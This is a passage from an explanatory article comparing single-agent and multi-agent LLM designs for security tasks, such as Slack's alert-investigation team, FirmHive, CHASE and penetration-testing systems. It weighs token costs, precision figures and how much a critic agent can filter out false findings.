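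With stronger models such as GPT-5.3 Codex and Kimi K2.6, subagents lowered the peak context on more than 80% of tasks but substantially increased total token use. A subagent doesn't have access to the main agent's context, so the main agent has to repeat the information the subagent needs. Agents also used more skills per task when those skills ran as subagents. The five-agent example uses fewer tokens because it fixes the total at 50 calls, whereas the agents in this study could do more work.

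Some of that extra work may have been necessary. Weaker models that loaded the skills into one context often stopped early, which kept their context and token use low. Comparing token use alone could therefore make the single-context setup look more efficient than it was.

Subagents solved more tasks than a single context only when the instructions specified what each subagent needed and what it should return. The original instructions for 64 tasks from the SkillsBench benchmark rarely specified this, and subagents did no better than a single context. When new instructions included these details, subagents scored higher, especially with smaller models. The new instructions came from successful runs on the same tasks, so scores may be lower on unfamiliar tasks, although the subagents and the single context both had this help.

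One of the new skills converts a vulnerability scanner's output into a table. It takes the scanner's report, the required columns and a severity filter, and returns records with fixed fields such as package name and version. A subagent can do this without knowing anything else about the investigation. Judging whether a function is dangerous is harder to delegate, because the answer may depend on a check that the main agent saw in another file.

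### Slack's team of investigators

Slack's alert-investigation service began in May 2025 as a single agent with a prompt of about 300 words. According to *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents*, the agent's results were sometimes excellent, but at other times it jumped to a convenient conclusion. Telling it to question its evidence had mixed success, so the engineers made that questioning a separate task.

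The service now has a director, four experts and a critic. The director asks the questions and decides when to stop. The experts cover access and logins, cloud systems, source code and configuration, and information about known threats. Each expert has its own data sources. The critic checks what the experts report.

In the discovery phase, the director sends a question to all four experts so that they examine every available data source. In the tracing phase that follows, it chooses one expert at a time to question. After each round, the critic reviews the findings and the director decides whether to continue. The number of rounds has no preset limit.

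The scaffold passes no message history from one agent run to the next. Three documents take its place:

- The journal contains the director's decisions, observations, confirmed facts, open questions, actions and hypotheses. Every agent receives it.
- The review contains the critic's score and comments for each finding. The critic starts from a summary and can open any tool call, its result, and the list of tools the expert had. It can therefore notice a badly designed search as well as a misread result.
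- The timeline combines the credible findings in order. The critic builds it from the latest review, the previous timeline and the journal, and lists up to three important gaps.

This arrangement keeps most of the raw text away from the director. The experts use low-cost models to read large amounts of data, the critic uses a mid-priced model, and the director uses the most expensive model to read the condensed results.

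Slack's critic gave the 170,000 findings mentioned earlier these scores:

| Score | Label | Evidence | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | Trustworthy | Several sources, no contradiction | 37.7% |
| 0.7–0.89 | Highly plausible | One source | 25.4% |
| 0.5–0.69 | Plausible | Mixed | 11.1% |
| 0.3–0.49 | Speculative | Poor | 10.4% |
| 0.0–0.29 | Misguided | None, or misinterpreted | 15.4% |

The critic rated 25.8% of the findings below "plausible". This is not an error rate, because a true finding belongs in the lowest class if it has no citation, and a false finding can score well if two sources are misleading in the same way. Neither of Slack's two articles compares the critic's scores with known answers.

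They also contain no test of the team against a single agent on the same alerts, although Slack claims that the team's investigations are more thorough and trustworthy than any single agent's. The early prototype allows only an informal comparison. When the engineers replaced it, they changed the output format and the sequence of tasks as well as the number of agents.

In one investigation, an expert judged that a monitoring process handled its credentials securely, but a critic examined the same evidence and found a credential exposed in the command line of a parent process. The director then changed the focus of the investigation, and Slack referred the problem to the team that owned the service. The critic could find the credential because the expert had already retrieved the relevant record. It would have been much less likely to notice something that no expert had looked up.

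The kernel-module case shows how a shared document can weaken the check that several experts provide. The director recorded a preliminary assessment of "false positive" in its journal at 09:35:15 and prepared a targeted query for an expert 36 seconds later. At 09:40:47 it noted that all four experts agreed. Every agent receives the journal, so at least some of the experts had probably read the verdict before they finished searching. The verdict was correct, but their agreement does not amount to four independent opinions. Slack warns that too much shared information encourages confirmation bias.

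### Hundreds of agents for one firmware image

FirmHive, the firmware system by Zhang and colleagues, divides the work much further. Any agent can start others: an agent assigned to a directory starts agents for its subdirectories and files, and one assigned to a compiled program starts agents for individual functions. Each agent gets a fresh context and at most 30 steps. The hardest task, finding complete paths from outside input to a dangerous operation, used a median of 248 agents per firmware image.

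Separate contexts make it harder to connect facts from different parts of the firmware. One agent may find a memory error in a shared library while another finds that the library handles outside input. FirmHive therefore has a shared store where file agents save findings with their evidence and look for related ones. FirmHive did worse in a test without the store, especially on vulnerabilities that spanned several files.

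Zhang and colleagues compared FirmHive with simpler designs that used the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1. These are the averages per image on the hardest task:

| Design | Alerts | Steps | Tokens | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.1 | 47 | 0.21 million | 0.19 million |
| Team with a fixed plan | 1.4 | 290 | 2.36 million | 1.69 million |
| Team with a lead agent | 2.1 | 430 | 2.06 million | 0.98 million |
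| FirmHive | 36.8 | 5,007 | 17.43 million | 0.47 million |

FirmHive raised about 33 times as many alerts as the single agent but used 83 times as many tokens, so the comparison can't separate the effect of better organisation from that of doing more work. A fairer test would run the single agent separately on each directory until it had used as many tokens as FirmHive. The token counts probably omit the resent history, since they average only about 3,500 per step for FirmHive and 4,500 for the single agent.

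FirmHive's alerts were also more often correct. In a manual check of alerts from five tasks, 82% of FirmHive's were correct, compared with 42% for the team with a lead agent and 25% for the single agent. If those rates held on the hardest task, FirmHive would use about 570,000 tokens per correct alert and the single agent would use 760,000. FirmHive would still have an advantage, but a far smaller one than the number of alerts suggests.

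The 71% precision reported earlier comes from a separate check of the hardest task. The researchers examined 200 alerts that FirmHive had accepted as real. They confirmed 142 (71%) and rejected 42 (21%), but did not explain what happened to the other 16 (8%).

Zhang and colleagues also examined 100 alerts that FirmHive had dismissed as false and found that 26 were real vulnerabilities. They consider these misses acceptable in exchange for higher precision. That may be right, but a security team that reads only the accepted alerts will miss those vulnerabilities.

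### A smaller team for malicious packages

*CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) uses a supervisor agent and two worker agents to find malicious packages on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. One worker decodes hidden code, and the other investigates web addresses and downloads what they point to. The supervisor revises its plan after each result.

As in Slack's service, the agents do not receive one another's message histories. The scaffold keeps the source code, a log of completed tasks and a list of remaining ones in a central record, and gives each worker only what it needs. Some tools also handle error-prone details. For example, one calculates a file's hash (a long string that identifies the file) and looks it up, so no model has to copy the string.

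Toda and Mori tested CHASE on 500 malicious and 2,500 harmless packages. On the first attempt, it identified 492 of the malicious packages and ran out of time on the other eight, for a recall of 98.4%. It finished analyzing 2,475 of the harmless packages and wrongly flagged two. With up to two more attempts, it correctly classified every package that had timed out.

CHASE raised only two false alarms, but malicious packages are much rarer in practice than in this test. If one package in 1,000 were malicious and CHASE's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 45% of its alarms would be false. The malicious packages also came from a public collection of known malware, and the web worker could look up their addresses in threat databases. In one example, it found that seven security vendors had already flagged a link, but a newly uploaded package may have no such record.

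CHASE read only the files that run when someone installs or imports a package, and the Python files those files import. An earlier study found that 87.6% of malicious packages start their attack at install or import, so the test does not cover packages that start it another way.

It is also unclear how much the team structure contributed. Toda and Mori compared CHASE with a single agent that used the supervisor's model and had all the workers' tools. The single agent lost focus and took unplanned actions, but the comparison covered only three packages.

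Dividing the work did not prevent errors of judgement. Both false alarms came from mistaking insecure code for malicious code. The timeouts occurred when the supervisor asked for unnecessary detail, such as a vulnerability check of every outside package. Reports that correctly judged a package harmless could still contain exaggerated warnings. Three security professionals rated one such report 3.0 out of 5 for reliability on average.

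### Shared memory in penetration testing

In 2024, Zhu and colleagues had already used a team of penetration-testing agents against zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. In *From Capabilities to Performance*, Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025) compared three general models with three modular systems, which divide roles such as planning and writing commands among several components. They left out Zhu and colleagues' system because its code was not public.

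One modular system needed less human help than the models working alone, and two needed more. Across seven kinds of task, PenHeal needed 5 interventions in total, PentestGPT 34 and AutoAttacker 49, compared with 23 to 29 for GPT-4, Gemini and Claude on their own. Huang and colleagues had to rebuild PenHeal and AutoAttacker from published descriptions, so the originals might have performed differently. Still, dividing a system into parts was not enough to make it reliable.

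Systems whose components did not share information were the most likely to repeat commands or tasks they had already completed. Huang and colleagues therefore added a system-wide memory and messaging between components, along with three other features, including adaptive planning. They conclude that these additions significantly improved the modular systems, particularly on complex, multi-step tasks.

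This is good evidence that agents with separate contexts need a way to share facts. It is weaker evidence for using a team at all, because a single agent already has its facts in one context for as long as the scaffold keeps them there.

### Comparisons at equal budgets

Most of these studies gave the team more tokens, different tools or both. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) kept the tools, instructions and computing budget the same. They tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure. In the four types of team, agents worked separately, reported to a lead agent, discussed the task as equals, or discussed it as equals while also reporting to a lead agent.

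| Benchmark | Single agent | Team with a lead agent | Best type of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because one can read company filings while another reads the news. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before, and the agents used their budget dividing work that one agent could finish in three steps. Across all benchmarks and team types, the average change relative to a single agent was −0.3%, but the changes ranged from −70.0% to +80.8%.

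Security work includes both kinds of task. Four experts can search separate log sources at the same time, like the financial analysts. Following one value through a chain of functions is closer to the Minecraft tasks. So even when a team searches a whole program in parallel, it may be better to have a single agent follow each suspicious path.

These runs were very short, however, averaging 4,800 tokens each, while a single call in the 50-call example adds 4,000. The single agents in this study had no long history to lose track of, so the comparison includes the overhead of coordination but almost none of the benefit of a lower peak context. The result could be different for runs of several million tokens.

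Kim and colleagues also suggest that more agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of tasks. The effect behind this threshold was no longer statistically significant after their stricter checks, and some results on both sides of the threshold don't fit it. On the command-line tasks, a single agent scored 34.4%, but a team with a lead agent did worse. On the office tasks, a single agent scored 62.9%, but a team that discussed the tasks as equals did better.

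The study reports error amplification of 17.2 for agents that worked separately and 4.4 for teams with a lead agent. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' records, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not of how many more mistakes the teams made. Judging by average success rates, separate agents failed 1.18 times as often as a single agent, and teams with a lead agent failed 1.01 times as often. Error amplification also did not help to predict performance once the study accounted for other features of the teams.

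Teams whose agents reviewed each other's work, or had a lead agent review it, made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average. Teams with a lead agent were also less likely to overlook facts established earlier. But the teams completed no more tasks overall, perhaps because coordination used tokens that the agents needed for the work itself. A security team could still benefit from fewer false statements.

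More agents also need more coordination. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, compared with 7.2 for one. In software development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but total tokens kept rising as the team grew, so eight is not necessarily the cheapest team size. It may not be the most accurate either.

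### What gets lost between agents

A report from one agent to another is a kind of summary, so it can fail in the same way as compaction. In the earlier program, a check ensures that a message contains enough data but does not limit the data to the eight bytes available. One expert might report that the program validates the length, and another that the copy operation is safe if the length has been validated. The lead agent could then combine these reasonable-sounding reports and wrongly conclude that there is no flaw, because no agent has seen the check and the copy together.

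FirmHive reduces this risk by requiring each report to include code excerpts and a record of the path. The successive agents in CHAP also depend on written reports, but a team's lead agent has to combine many of them at once.

The lead agent can become a bottleneck because it has to read every expert's report. Five reports of 2,000 tokens each give it only 10,000 tokens to read. With FirmHive's median of 248 agents, it would have 496,000, more than twice the peak context that the five-agent team was meant to avoid. The lead agent also has to decide how to divide the work before anyone knows how many files matter or how long the chains of functions are.

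Zhang and colleagues ran FirmHive and a team with a lead agent ten times each on ten firmware images. The two designs used similar numbers of agents (190 and 150 on average), but FirmHive found 36.8 verified alerts per image and the team with a lead agent found 3.3. The 30-step limit applied to each agent rather than to the whole team, so FirmHive may still have done more work in total.

A tree of agents avoids the bottleneck by having each agent report only to the one that started it. But a detail from the bottom of the tree must then pass through several reports to reach the top, and any agent along the way may leave it out. Repeated compaction can lose details in the same way.

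It is unclear which agents need the strongest model. Slack gives its most expensive model to the director. In a web-research test by Kim and colleagues, teams with strong workers and a weaker lead agent did better than teams with a strong lead and weaker workers. If an expert overlooks a log entry, even a capable director can't take it into account. But the experts read most of the text, so giving them the strongest model would cost the most.

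### How much a critic can remove

Suppose the experts submit 100 findings and 26 of them are false. A critic removes 80% of the false findings and, by mistake, 5% of the true ones. That leaves 5.2 false findings and 70.3 true ones on average:

- Share of false findings after review = 5.2 ÷ (5.2 + 70.3) = 6.9%

These rates are invented, and the result depends on the critic catching the experts' mistakes. A critic built on the same model may accept the same misreading. If it shares half the experts' mistakes and catches none of those, it removes 80% of the other 13 false findings, and 15.6 remain in total.

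| Review | False findings left | True findings left | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 74.0 | 26.0% |
| One critic | 5.2 | 70.3 | 6.9% |
| One critic that shares half the experts' mistakes | 15.6 | 70.3 | 18.2% |
| Two independent critics | 1.0 | 66.8 | 1.5% |
| Two critics that always agree | 5.2 | 70.3 | 6.9% |

Correlated errors also limit how much a second critic helps. It reduces the share of false findings from 6.9% to 1.5% if its mistakes are independent of the first critic's, but only adds cost if it always makes the same decision as the first. Real critics probably fall in between.

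Slack uses a stronger model for the critic than for the experts, which may help with mistakes that come from limited ability. It can't help when the evidence is misleading, or when the critic and the experts misunderstand a rule in the same way. Using a model from another company might reduce shared misunderstandings. The only related evidence here comes from 13 combinations that Kim and colleagues tested on web research, where mixed teams with a lead agent scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. That test measured how well whole teams did the work, not how well one model catches another's false findings.

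Running the code avoids the problem for claims that a test can settle, because the program's behaviour does not depend on any model's assessment.

A review can also find real problems that an earlier pass missed. InfoQ's *How Figma Uses AI Agents for Security* reports that a second review step improved the software company's detection of known bugs by about 30%. This is Figma's own figure, and its engineers point out that testing agents on old bugs can measure how many real problems they find, but does little to measure how many of their reports are false.

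A critic can also dismiss true findings, and these mistakes are easy to overlook. In the example with one critic, 3.7 of the 24.5 dismissed findings (15%) are true. Of the alerts that FirmHive dismissed, 26% were true. People can estimate how often a critic accepts false findings and dismisses true ones by checking random samples of both the accepted and the dismissed findings. The samples should come from the experts' own reports, since a critic that catches mistakes invented for a test may still miss the ones it shares with the experts.
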